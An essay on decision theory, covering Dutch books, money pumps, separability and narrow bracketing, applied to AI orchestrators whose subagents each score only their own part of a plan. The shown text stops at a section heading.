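# Does delegation to subagents push AI agents to value each subgoal separately?

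## What does it mean to value a plan as a whole, and what does delegation change?

An AI agent built on a language model can act as an orchestrator, dividing a task among other model instances, called subagents, and combining their results. A subagent usually sees only what the orchestrator passes to it, so its part tends to be judged by a local score, which is a standard for choosing, rewarding or accepting one part without looking at the whole plan. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, have long asked whether good choices on the parts add up to a good plan. Philosophers came to this question through a dispute about bets, which is the source of most of the vocabulary.

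### Expected utility and two ways to lose money

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. Take a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability p(o) for each outcome o, and give every outcome a number u(o), its utility. The expected utility of a prospect X is then

EU(X) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of p(o) × u(o),

and the theory requires an agent to prefer prospects with a higher sum. The sum runs over the different ways things might turn out, only one of which will happen. It does not run over the parts of a plan, all of which happen.

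John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit a ranking of this kind exactly when they satisfy four axioms. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), slightly simplified, they are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
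- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference between A and B survives mixing each with the same third prospect at the same odds.

Money-pump arguments defend requirements on rational preferences by showing how people who violate them can be led to lose money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who has a job offer and a corrupt dean. The professor has a contract for a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, but he prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, he prefers the original full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges 20 dollars a swap, so after three swaps the professor is back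 to his original contract and has lost 60 dollars, and the dean can begin again. The argument's conclusion is that preferences that run in a circle are irrational.

A Dutch book does the same to degrees of belief. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines it as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. Suppose P and Q cannot both be true. Someone will pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if P, and 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Q, but will sell a bet that returns a dollar if either is true for 60 cents. A bookie sells him the first two bets and buys the third. The payoffs cancel whatever happens, so he loses 20 cents. His prices violate the rule that the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up, and the loss is supposed to show what is wrong with violating it.

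### The package principle

In the story about the 20 cents, the bettor found each bet acceptable at its price but never agreed to the three together. Getting from the single prices to the combined one requires a further premise, known as the package principle or value additivity. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it as the claim that the price an agent should pay for two bets together is the sum of the prices she should pay for each separately.

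Where exactly it enters is clearest in Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. Write V for the value of a bet. The Dutch book needs two equalities:

V(bet on P) + V(bet on Q) = V(both bets) = V(bet on "P or Q").

The second equality is hard to deny. Both bets together pay the same as the bet on "P or Q" in every case, so an agent who values them differently is putting two values on one thing. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how someone describes the options, and Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. The first equality is the package principle, which consistency does not support, because goods in combination are often worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

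Frederic Schick made this objection prominent in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). The value of a bet A to someone who already has bet B is whatever A adds:

v(A given B) = v(A and B) − v(B).

This equals v(A) only if the two values are independent, so that v(A and B) is v(A) + v(B). Suppose the bettor above values the pair of bets at 60 cents, the same as the bet on "P or Q", but still values each bet at 40 cents when it comes alone. Once he holds the bet on P, the bet on Q is worth 60 − 40 = 20 cents to him. The bookie asks 40 cents, so the bettor declines and loses nothing, although his degrees of belief are as incoherent as before.

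People with ordinary beliefs also value packages this way, so it isn't just a trick for rescuing people with strange ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man who has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus. He might take either of two 2-dollar bets on its own for a chance at a newspaper to read on the ride. He would refuse to take both, because he could then lose all his money and have to walk home.

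Some invented numbers show how far the sum of the bets' separate values can be from the value of taking both. Suppose the ride has a utility of 10 to him and the newspaper, which costs 3 dollars, a utility of 1. Each bet returns 5 dollars with probability one half, independently of the other. With no bet he rides without a paper, for an expected utility of 10. With one bet he rides for certain and gets the paper half the time, for 10.5. With both bets he has a three-in-four chance of ride and paper together and a one-in-four chance of walking, for 0.75 × 11 = 8.25. Each bet alone adds 0.5, so by the package principle the two should add 1, but together they subtract 1.75. Given the first bet, the second is worth −2.25. The man values the bets this way because both draw on the same bus fare, and he breaks none of the four axioms in doing so.

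Two bets can also be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. In Hájek's version, neither bet alone pays enough for a bus ticket, but the two together do. He also describes a case where the bets interact through their odds rather than their payoffs. A man is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood. It is fairly common for one step of a plan to change the odds on which another step depends.

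Defenders of Dutch books usually answer that the bets should pay in utility instead of dollars, which would remove the problem with the fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer assumes, directly or indirectly, that utilities add up. Hájek objects that theorists normally define utilities through a proof that already assumes rational preferences and also yields probabilities, which makes the Dutch book redundant. Armendt, in the most sympathetic reply, suggests that someone who balks at combined losses should have balked earlier, at the assumption that a person willing to risk 1 dollar to win 6 will also risk 2 to win 12. On this view, the objection is to stable betting odds more than to addition. But he grants that this covers only packages worth less than the sum of their parts, and he defends the betting story as an illustration of how belief guides action, without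 claiming that real choices work that way.

This is a reasonable defence of probabilities, but it is much weaker when applied to plans. A theorist can stipulate that a bet pays in utility, whereas someone choosing real actions has to take the consequences in whatever form they come, such as bus fares. The natural starting point for plans is package valuation, which means ranking whole plans in a way that need not follow from separate values of their parts.

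Valuing the swaps as a package also protects the professor from the dean, but only if he refuses before the first swap. Together, the three swaps leave him with his original contract and 60 dollars less. Once he has paid 40 dollars and has the associate professorship, though, he prefers to make the last swap. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this simple pump, but he builds others meant to catch agents who look ahead. The professor who loses his 60 dollars follows what Gustafsson calls myopic choice: he assesses each offer as if it were the only one he would ever get. Rabinowicz traces exploitation set-ups in general to piecemeal choice, in which an agent decides on each component separately. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether an agent can avoid choosing that way.

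### Three kinds of separability

Some notation helps from here on. Write a plan as x = (x1, ..., xn), where x1 is what the agent does in the first part, x2 in the second and so on, and let V(x) be the value of the whole. V is additive if there is a value for each part such that

V(x) = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + ... + vn(xn).

V is separable across parts if the better option for each part is the same whatever happens in the others, and non-separable if the better option for at least one part depends on the rest of the plan.

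Every additive valuation is separable, because a higher term always makes a higher sum, but a separable valuation need not be additive. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, imagines a shopper who always wants more apples, however many bananas are in the basket, though each extra apple matters less to him the more bananas there are. Somebody who buys only the apples can rank two bags of them correctly without knowing the number of bananas, but can't tell what the bigger bag is worth without it. The package principle is a claim of additivity, while choosing each part correctly on its own requires only separability across parts, so delegation might require separability without additivity.

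Weirich values separability because it lets an agent rank wholes by looking at one part and ignoring what the options have in common. He also notes that the agent has to score that part in the right way. Someone who tastes pepper on its own may prefer less of it, even though two dashes are better than one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The better amount is the same with either salad, so the valuation of meals is separable in the sense just given, but a cook who went by the taste of pepper alone would choose the wrong amount for both. Separability across parts guarantees that an agent could choose correctly using some local score, but not that the score somebody has actually written down is the right one.

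His example of outright failure uses gloves. Two slots each take a left or a right glove, and only a mixed pair is any good, so which glove is better for the first slot depends on which glove is in the second.

Decision theory also uses the word "separability" in two senses that don't concern the parts of a plan. One is the independence axiom, which amounts to separability across chance outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's decision theory entry illustrates the axiom with a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn.

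| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 dollars | 2,500 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
| L2 | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
| L3 | 0 dollars | 2,500 dollars | 0 dollars |
| L4 | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 0 dollars |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have 2,400 dollars for certain. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing either way and the bigger prize seems worth the slight extra risk. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. People with both preferences let what they would get on ticket 50 affect how they feel about ticket 1, but independence requires them to ignore what the options share, so no assignment of utilities fits their preferences.

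This chooser violates independence even though he makes a single decision with no parts to separate. The man at the bus stop satisfies independence, but his valuation is non-separable across parts. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that two bets on the same evening both happen and can compete for the same 4 dollars, while ticket 1 and ticket 50 never both come up. Defenders and critics of independence disagree about whether outcomes that exclude one another may properly affect each other's value, but we don't need to settle that dispute to see that two gloves affect each other's value.

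The third kind is separability across time. Weirich calls the future separable from the past if the ranking of futures is the same whatever the past was like. The past can still affect how good a future is. For example, past training lets a tennis professional get more out of future tennis, but the better future still makes for the better life. Gustafsson relies on a related principle, Decision-Tree Separability, under which a choice should depend only on the options still open and not on those the agent has already passed up.

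Separability across time differs from separability across parts, though the two are easy to confuse because parts often come one after another. Suppose the man at the bus stop hears about the second bet only after paying for the first. He refuses it, and he doesn't need to remember the first bet to do so, because the 2 dollars left in his pocket are reason enough. He judges the package correctly by looking only at what is still open to him. But if the professor refuses the third swap because of the two before it, when he would accept the same swap from the same position with a different history, he has to let the past count for its own sake, which Gustafsson's principle forbids.

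### Two subagents and one fault

In the next example, subagents make the choices. An orchestrator has to find a fault that lies in either module A of a program, with probability 0.6, or module B, with probability 0.4. It has two subagents, each with time to search one module, and neither knows what the other is doing. A subagent that searches the right module finds the fault. The table gives the probability that at least one of them finds it.

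| | Second subagent searches A | Second subagent searches B |
|---|---|---|
| First subagent searches A | 0.6 | 1 |
| First subagent searches B | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose each subagent scores a module by the probability that its own search there will succeed. Module A scores 0.6 and module B scores 0.4, so both subagents search A. They find the fault 60 per cent of the time, and the second search adds nothing. A planner who evaluates the two searches together would send one subagent to each module and always find the fault. This example has the same structure as Weirich's gloves, including the ranking of the four pairs: the two that cover both modules tie for best, followed by searching A twice, then B twice.

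The package principle ranks the worse plan first here. By addition, two searches of A are worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, an impossible probability, and the split is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Schick's formula ranks the plans correctly. Given that one subagent searches A, a second search of A adds 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and a search of B adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These amounts are the marginal contributions of the second search, and computing them requires knowing about the first.

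The joint judgement is coherent. If finding the fault has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0, the numbers in the table are expected utilities. The split has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and the double search of A has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An agent that picks the split satisfies all four axioms, and no bookie can exploit it, even though its valuation is not separable across parts. The subagents are not irrational either, since each maximises the expected value of its own score. The loss comes from the mismatch between those scores and V.

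Joint judgement is therefore useful to two different agents. Schick's bettor, whose prices are incoherent, needs it to avoid a sure loss. The orchestrator has coherent preferences but needs it because a second search of the same module is redundant. If delegation took joint judgement away, both would be worse off, but only in the bettor's case would that be an argument for expected utility.

A single agent working alone would be unlikely to make the subagents' mistake. It would look in A, find nothing and go on to B, without having to think about packages. When two subagents work at the same time, somebody has to make sure they don't both search the same place. The orchestrator can easily do that in this example by telling one subagent to search A and the other to search B, which delegates the searching but not the choice of where to search. But a real search involves further choices, such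 as how long to persist or whether to change a file that the other module also uses, and the orchestrator cannot make all of them in advance without doing the work itself. Each choice it leaves to a subagent raises the question about A and B again, usually without a table of probabilities to answer it.

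## Why does deciding piece by piece make incoherent preferences costly?

In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz argues that whether an agent can be exploited by a money pump or Dutch book depends on how it makes decisions, as well as on whether its preferences or probabilities are bad. He considers an agent who is competent at logic and arithmetic, prefers to be better off and acts accordingly. He claims that a bookie can exploit this agent only if the agent decides on the offers one at a time instead of all together.

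If Rabinowicz is right, the arguments show only that anyone who wants to choose piecemeal without losing by it should satisfy the constraints. They do not prove that violating the constraints is irrational in itself. Rabinowicz thinks that transitivity and the probability axioms probably are requirements of rationality, but that their defenders need other arguments to show this.

A Dutch book made of a single bet seems to contradict Rabinowicz's (2014) claim, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, that Dutch books depend on the agent deciding piecemeal. Someone who gives a logical truth a probability below one will sell a bet on it for less than the stake, and so must lose money. Rabinowicz replies that this seller either fails to recognise the logical truth or does not mind losing money, so the case falls outside his claim.

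### Three bets and three subagents

His main example has the same form as the 20-cent Dutch book. A and B cannot both be true. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2 but gives "A or B" a probability of 3/4, where the addition rule requires 1. Each bet pays a stake S if won, and the agent will buy or sell it for S times the probability it gives to winning. A bookie therefore sells the agent bets on A and on B for S/2 each, and buys a bet on "A or B" from the agent for 3S/4.

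Rabinowicz discusses a single bettor, so the following application to subagents is not his. Suppose an orchestrator holds these three probabilities and gives each of three subagents one price and the authority to accept one bet at that price. Each subagent compares its offer with its price, finds the offer fair and accepts.

| What happens | First subagent buys the bet on A | Second subagent buys the bet on B | Third subagent sells the bet on "A or B" | Total |
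|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +S/2 | −S/2 | −S/4 | −S/4 |
| B is true | −S/2 | +S/2 | −S/4 | −S/4 |
| Neither is true | −S/2 | −S/2 | +3S/4 | −S/4 |

The orchestrator loses S/4 whatever happens, which is $25 if the stake S is $100. No subagent could have found the error by checking its own work, because each has only one price and the three prices are incoherent only in combination.

A single agent deciding on all three bets has eight combinations to choose from. Accepting all three loses S/4 in every case and refusing all three loses nothing, so accepting all three is dominated, and a competent agent will avoid it without having to repair its probabilities first. Rabinowicz suggests that the agent could still buy the bets on A and B, since that pair does not guarantee a loss, but the pair costs S and returns at most S, so it can't make a profit. In his better example, from 2014, the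 agent sells the bet on "A or B" and refuses the other two, which wins 3S/4 if neither proposition is true and loses S/4 otherwise.

Subagents can know what the others will do and still accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In the search for the fault, such knowledge would have been enough, because a subagent that knew its partner was searching module A would have gone to B. But suppose the first subagent here knows that the other two will accept their bets whatever it does. If it refuses, the orchestrator loses 3S/4 if A is true and gains S/4 if A is false, which at a probability of 1/2 is an expected loss of S/4. If it accepts, the orchestrator loses S/4 for certain. The marginal contribution of the bet on A is therefore zero, so even the smallest bonus for accepting would lead the subagent to accept.

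The second subagent is in the same position. If the third refuses, the orchestrator breaks even when A or B is true and loses S when neither is. The orchestrator puts the probability of neither at 1/4, so its expected loss is S/4, the same as its loss if the third subagent accepts. With a small bonus on each bet, three fully informed subagents would each have a reason to accept a package they all know will lose money. They can avoid the loss only by deciding together or having someone decide for them.

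Whether the orchestrator loses money also depends on which bets the bookie chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Hájek calls a "Czech book", in which the bookie reverses every bet. At the same three prices, the orchestrator would then be certain to gain S/4. Incoherent prices lead to a loss only when somebody offers the wrong bets by chance or, more worryingly, chooses them to make a profit.

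An agent can also protect itself by setting a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it. Rabinowicz notes that the bookie profits only if the agent sells the bet on "A or B" for less than it pays for the bets on A and B combined. If the subagents would pay at most 0.35S for each of those two bets and would sell the bet on "A or B" for no less than 0.8S, the bookie cannot profit from this set of bets, even though the underlying probabilities are still incoherent. Each subagent can follow this policy on its own, but it will turn down many fair bets.

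### Offers that come one after another

An agent can also choose piecemeal over time, by leaving each decision until the offer arrives, as the professor with circular preferences does. If he looks ahead instead, the dean's simple scheme fails. He can work out that he would accept the third swap if he reached it, so he refuses the second and stops after one, with the assistant professorship and 20 dollars less.

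Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows how a persistent dean can still exploit the professor. The dean offers swaps over three rounds, and whenever the professor refuses one, the dean offers it again in the next round. What the professor ends up with then depends only on how many swaps he makes.

By his own preferences, each extra swap is worth its 20-dollar fee, so in the last round he will swap whichever contract he is holding. Knowing this, he also swaps in the second round, because refusing would only mean one swap fewer in the end. In the first round he expects to swap twice more whatever he does, so he is choosing between three swaps and two, and he prefers three. He reasons correctly at every step and pays 60 dollars for the contract he started with. If he decided about all three rounds at once, he could keep that contract for free.

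Rabinowicz proves that this works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never become large enough to reverse a preference. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, illustrates the point with an ice-cream seller. Refusing the first trade does not secure the customer's original flavour, because the customer may accept the same trade later. Dougherty's own pump does not rely on reasoning backwards from the last round. However, Rabinowicz observes that it works only on cyclical preferences over packages with several components, and only if the preferences over those components are weakly separable.

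Persistence also rescues a Dutch book that shows why Rabinowicz won't equate being exploitable with being irrational. Imagine someone who suspects that he will undergo a brainwashing tonight that makes him unreasonably sceptical about A. Let E be the proposition that tomorrow he will give A a probability of at most 1/2. Today he gives E a probability of 1/5, and he gives A a probability of 3/4 on the assumption that E is true. He makes two purchases at prices he considers fair:

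- He pays 1 for a bet that returns 5 if E is true.
- He pays 15 for a bet that returns 20 if A is true, with a refund if E is false.

If E is true, the bookie offers him 10 for a bet on A with the same stake of 20, and by then he is willing to sell. He has made 4 on the first bet and lost 5 by buying at 15 and selling at 10, for a net loss of 1. If E is false, he loses 1 on the first bet and gets his refund on the second, so he still loses 1 overall.

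Refusing today's bets would not prevent tomorrow's offer. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, Skyrms (1993) has the exploiter pay a small premium for each transaction, so refusing today only loses the man the premium. But it would be absurd for him to abandon a well-founded suspicion of brainwashing to avoid a loss of 1. Instead, he should decide today about tomorrow's sale, if he can bind himself to that decision. An orchestrator that expects a subagent to misjudge A is in a similar position, except that it may be able to forbid the sale.

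### The agent with blinkers

Rabinowicz says that making decisions jointly may have considerable drawbacks and is often inconvenient, because people find it easier to deal with issues separately. Joint decisions over time also raise a problem of self-control, since someone who decides today what to do next month may not do it. He therefore thinks that arguments about offers spread over time give stronger reasons to satisfy the constraints.

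He finds the classic Dutch book, in which all the offers arrive at once, much less convincing. He writes that it would be extremely unrealistic to suppose that an agent could decide on each bet but not on the whole set. In 2014 Rabinowicz added that such an agent would have to wear "artificial blinkers", disregarding the other bets and its own decisions about them, and he called this kind of disunity "a purely theoretical construct".

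When an agent delegates to parallel subagents, each subagent may see only its own offer and so decide without considering the others. This happens through an ordinary division of labour, without any subagent having to ignore information it has. Rabinowicz found such a case hard to take seriously for a person, but it is fairly easy to build from several model instances.

He says in a footnote that he has in mind one undivided agent taking the issues separately, not different parts of an agent deciding different issues. Subagents also split the issues among different deciders. This doesn't change the table of losses, which depends only on who accepted what, but it makes it harder to say that anyone in particular was irrational.

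Whether the subagents can commit the orchestrator matters more. If the three subagents only recommend their bets and the orchestrator signs, it sees all three together and can refuse the package, just as the single agent can. If each subagent signs its own bet, the loss is guaranteed before anyone has seen the three bets together. So subagents working in parallel recreate Rabinowicz's blinkered agent only if they can also do things that the orchestrator can't undo.

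An agent sometimes does worse by making decisions in parallel than by making them in sequence. An example in Rabinowicz uses two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, one on heads and one on tails in the same coin toss. Each bet costs 10 and returns 25 if it wins, so taking both guarantees a profit of 5. The agent's probability for heads is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and it judges options by their lowest expected value within that range. For either bet alone, the lowest expected value is 0.2 × 25 − 10 = −5.

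An agent that looks ahead takes both bets when they come in sequence. Once it has taken the first, it will take the second, because it prefers a certain 5 to a lone bet worth −5. It can foresee this, so it takes the first. Rabinowicz points out that if the bets come together and the agent considers each separately, it rejects both and misses the sure profit. Two parallel subagents would do the same if each applied the same rule to its own bet. A single agent working through the bets in order would get the 5, even without deciding on them jointly.

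### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi, by contrast, argued in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that money pumps fail to prove that preferences must not run in a circle. According to Rabinowicz, Levi held that only the arguments with simultaneous offers are valid. In a classic Dutch book, the agent accepts all the bets when refusing them all would have left it better off whatever happened, and it is irrational to choose a dominated option.

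At the first offer, the professor facing the persistent dean can only predict his later choices, not make them. The three chances to refuse come at different times, so refusing all three is never a single option for him. Levi compares the 60 dollars to a tax on cyclical preferences. Being liable to a tax may be unpleasant, but it isn't irrational.

Levi's distinction rests on control, and timing matters only because a single deliberator normally controls everything it decides at one moment. With subagents, decisions can be made at the same moment without one agent controlling them all. If the orchestrator could have vetoed the three bets, it could have refused them all, so by Levi's standard it chose badly. If it had already sent out subagents with authority to sign, and could only predict what they would do, it was in the professor's position and paid a tax. But it did control whether to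 send them out on those terms, so if it knew which offers were waiting, Levi's criticism applies to that earlier decision instead.

Rabinowicz concedes that his professor lacks the option of refusing throughout, which he had deliberately removed to make the exploitation unavoidable. In reply, he restores it. He supposes that the agent could settle the whole sequence at the start and would then stick to that decision, but never considers the matter that way. The agent now ignores an available dominating option, exactly as in the classic Dutch book, where the agent could have considered the three bets together but did not. If the argument is valid in one case, it should be valid in the other.

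Levi answered that ignoring available options is irrational in itself, whether or not the ignored options are better. If he is right, piecemeal choice alone would be at fault for the sure loss, and the loss would no longer be a reason to have coherent probabilities or transitive preferences.

Rabinowicz thinks Levi demands too much, because almost every option has more detailed versions that nobody considers. He proposes two weaker requirements. The options an agent considers should cover every possibility, as "accept this bet" and "refuse it" do. And if the agent considers a dominated option, it should also consider at least one option that dominates it. The piecemeal bettor satisfies both requirements, because it never considers the option "accept all three".

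The second requirement is too lenient because, as Levi complained, it excuses the bettor for never considering the bets as a package. Still, Rabinowicz is surely right that no agent can consider everything. Three offers that an agent can accept or refuse make 8 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. An agent has little excuse for not checking 8 combinations, but it can hardly check a billion, so whether deciding piece by piece is reasonable depends on how much work it would take to consider the offers together.

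Joint choice also requires the agent to have a view about the whole set of options, which it may lack. The professor would not choose to pay 60 dollars for his own contract, but his preferences between pairs do not determine which of the other three outcomes he should pick. Levi regards this as the real objection to cyclical preferences. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still find something worth choosing when it considers all the options together, and vicious if it can't, in which case joint choice is little help.

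Rabinowicz's thesis leaves open how difficult unity is for an artificial agent. His reasons for thinking it difficult concern people, who get tired of complicated choices and break their own resolutions. An orchestrator instead has to pass information between subagents, wait for all of them to report and compare combinations. It may not need to compare many. To avoid the sure loss on the three bets, it only has to compare the assembled package with doing nothing before anyone signs. That check would not help with Elga's two bets, because both subagents would have declined and the package would be the same as doing nothing. The orchestrator would have to think of accepting both bets itself.

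## Does separate scoring favour expected utility, or something narrower?

The orchestrator that lost S/4 had incoherent probabilities, but deciding separately can be unsafe even for subagents that all maximise expected utility. Economists study this problem as narrow bracketing, which means making each of several decisions as if the others did not exist. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that anyone who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions, unless their preferences have constant absolute risk aversion, which most expected utility maximisers lack.

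### The Tversky and Kahneman pair

The theorem generalises an example that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to read two decisions and then make both of them:

- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25 per cent chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75 per cent chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

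On average B pays $250, which is $10 more than A, while C and D both cost $750. As Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, report, about 85 per cent of people chose A and 87 per cent chose D. This fits prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Adding up the payoffs gives these totals:

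| Combination | Total |
|---|---|
| A and C | −$510 for certain |
| A and D | +$240 with probability 1/4, −$760 with probability 3/4 |
| B and C | +$250 with probability 1/4, −$750 with probability 3/4 |
| B and D | +$1,000 with probability 1/16, $0 with probability 6/16, −$1,000 with probability 9/16 |

Choosing B and C gives the same odds as choosing A and D, but leaves the person $10 better off in every outcome. Anyone who prefers more money to less and cares only about the total should choose B and C, however they feel about risk. Yet 73 per cent of participants chose A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people a direct choice between the two combined gambles, everyone took the better one.

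This kind of dominance is weaker than the sure loss in a Dutch book. Separate draws decide B and D, so with probability 3/16 D's gamble turns out well and B's doesn't. Someone who chose A and D then gains $240, whereas B and C would have lost $750. A and D is still the worse combination because its chance of reaching a given total is never higher than that of B and C, and for some totals it is lower.

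### Constant absolute risk aversion

For a utility function u of money, absolute risk aversion at x is −u''(x)/u'(x), which measures how sharply the curve bends compared with how steeply it rises. Suppose this equals the same number r at every x. Then, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only three forms are possible:

- u(x) = x, if r is zero and the agent is indifferent to risk.
- u(x) = −exp(−rx), if r is positive and the agent dislikes risk.
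- u(x) = exp(−rx), if r is negative and the agent likes risk.

An agent with one of these functions makes the same choice however rich it is. With the exponential forms, exp(−r(w + x)) = exp(−rw) × exp(−rx), so extra wealth w multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number and leaves their order alone. Other risks drop out the same way. If X is the gamble on offer and Y is an independent gamble that the agent already holds, then

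E[exp(−r(X + Y))] = E[exp(−rY)] × E[exp(−rX)],

where E is the expected value, and the term for Y is again common to all the options. With the linear form, wealth and other gambles just add a constant. So this agent loses nothing by ignoring its other decisions, provided that the risks are independent. Rabin and Weizsäcker state this as the converse of their theorem.

### How the theorem works

The proof uses a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good, and its risk premium, which is the gamble's expected value minus that amount. If an agent's risk aversion isn't constant, adding a fixed sum to every prize of some gamble will change that gamble's risk premium.

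Take an investor with $100 whose utility is the square root of her total wealth. (The numbers are invented.) She faces two decisions:

- $1 for certain, or a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $300.
- $299 for certain, or a separate coin toss that wins $125 or wins $525.

The second toss is the same as the first, but with $225 added to both prizes. The first would leave her with $0 or $400, for an expected utility of (0 + 20)/2 = 10. The $100 she already has also gives her a utility of 10, so she takes the extra dollar over the toss. The second toss, considered alone, would leave her with $225 or $625, for an expected utility of (15 + 25)/2 = 20. A sure $299 would bring her to $399, whose square root is slightly less than 20, so she takes the toss.

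Together, her choices win $126 or $526 with equal odds. The opposite choices would have won $199 or $599 with equal odds, which is $73 more at each level. She gave up $99 on average to avoid the risk in the first decision, when she could have avoided an equally large risk in the second for $26. If she compared all four combinations by her own utility function, she would rank the opposite pair highest.

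Rabin and Weizsäcker's general proof follows the same steps. Let L be a gamble and L + d the same gamble with d added to every prize, and suppose that L has the larger risk premium. In one decision, the agent chooses between L and a sure amount slightly above L's certainty equivalent. In the other, it chooses between L + d and a sure amount slightly below the certainty equivalent of L + d. The agent takes the sure amount in the first decision and the gamble in the second. The opposite choices would have left it with the same risk and more money, by almost the difference between the two premiums.

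This argument assumes only that preferences are complete, favour more money and assign every gamble a certainty equivalent. Because it doesn't assume expected utility, it also applies to many people who violate the independence axiom, including those who weight probabilities unevenly.

Partial attention to the whole does not remove the problem either. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider an agent that maximises a blend of the two kinds of score,

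k × E[u(total)] + (1 − k) × (the sum of E[u(part)] over the parts),

where k is the weight on the total. If u is smooth and its risk aversion isn't constant, then for any k below 1 there is a pair of independent decisions in which the agent chooses a dominated combination. An orchestrator that rewarded its subagents mainly for the overall result and slightly for their own parts would fit this description. But the result puts no lower limit on the loss, which could be tiny when k is close to 1.

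### Which valuations survive separate choice?

The investor with the square-root utility satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, and each of her two choices is correct by her own utility function if it is the only one she faces. Like Schick's bettor, she can avoid the loss by considering both offers together. This is a problem for anyone who defends expected utility by pointing to the losses of agents who make each choice separately, because maximising expected utility won't protect such an agent unless its risk aversion is also constant.

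Constant risk aversion is a demanding condition. Suppose an agent has r = 0.001 per dollar, just enough to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. It must refuse that bet even if it is a billionaire. It must also refuse an even chance of losing $700 or winning any sum, because no prize is large enough to offset that risk. Avoiding this result requires a much smaller r, which makes the agent almost indifferent to risk at ordinary stakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that constant risk aversion is not the best description of people, although they warn that estimates of risk aversion depend on what researchers assume about bracketing.

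The surviving class also includes valuations outside expected utility, so "narrower" does not quite describe it. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) identified every valuation that is safe when the decisions are independent. Their example is a bank where a trader chooses between two contracts on pork prices while an administrator chooses between two insurance policies for the building. Under mild continuity conditions, the bank can be sure that these uncoordinated choices do not add up to a dominated total only if both employees rank gambles by the same weighted average of certainty equivalents, each calculated with a constant r. The average may include the extreme cases, which are the expected value, the worst outcome and the best outcome.

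Only averages that put all their weight on one finite value of r belong to expected utility theory. Consider a rule that values a gamble at half its expected payoff plus half its worst payoff. Applied to the Allais lotteries from earlier, it gives:

| Lottery | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $2,409 | $0 | $1,204.50 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $825 | $0 | $412.50 |
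| L4 | $816 | $0 | $408 |

The rule prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, the pattern that no expected utility function can produce. Yet two subagents could apply the rule to independent decisions without choosing a dominated combination. Expected payoffs add up, as do the worst payoffs of independent gambles, so the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Choosing the more valuable option in each decision therefore gives a combination with the highest possible value, and any combination that dominated it would have to be worth at least as much.

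So an agent who follows this rule and violates independence can safely make each choice separately, while the investor who obeys all the axioms can't. The first agent is safe because its certainty equivalents add up across independent gambles, which is a version of the package principle. For expected utility maximisers, this additivity means constant risk aversion. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) also derives this result, starting from the same assumption. Separate scoring therefore gives an agent a reason to value independent gambles additively, but many agents can do that only by changing preferences that were already coherent.

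The requirement that both employees use the same valuation also matters. Suppose a cautious subagent finds a gamble as good as $40 and a bolder one finds it as good as $50, and both have constant risk aversion. The cautious subagent must choose between the gamble and $42, and takes the $42. The bolder subagent must choose between an independent copy of the gamble and $48, and takes the gamble. The orchestrator ends up with one gamble and $42, when it could have had one gamble and $48. Subagents that run on different models or follow different instructions about caution could easily disagree like this, even if none of them would make a dominated pair of choices alone.

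### Correlated risks, other goods and small stakes

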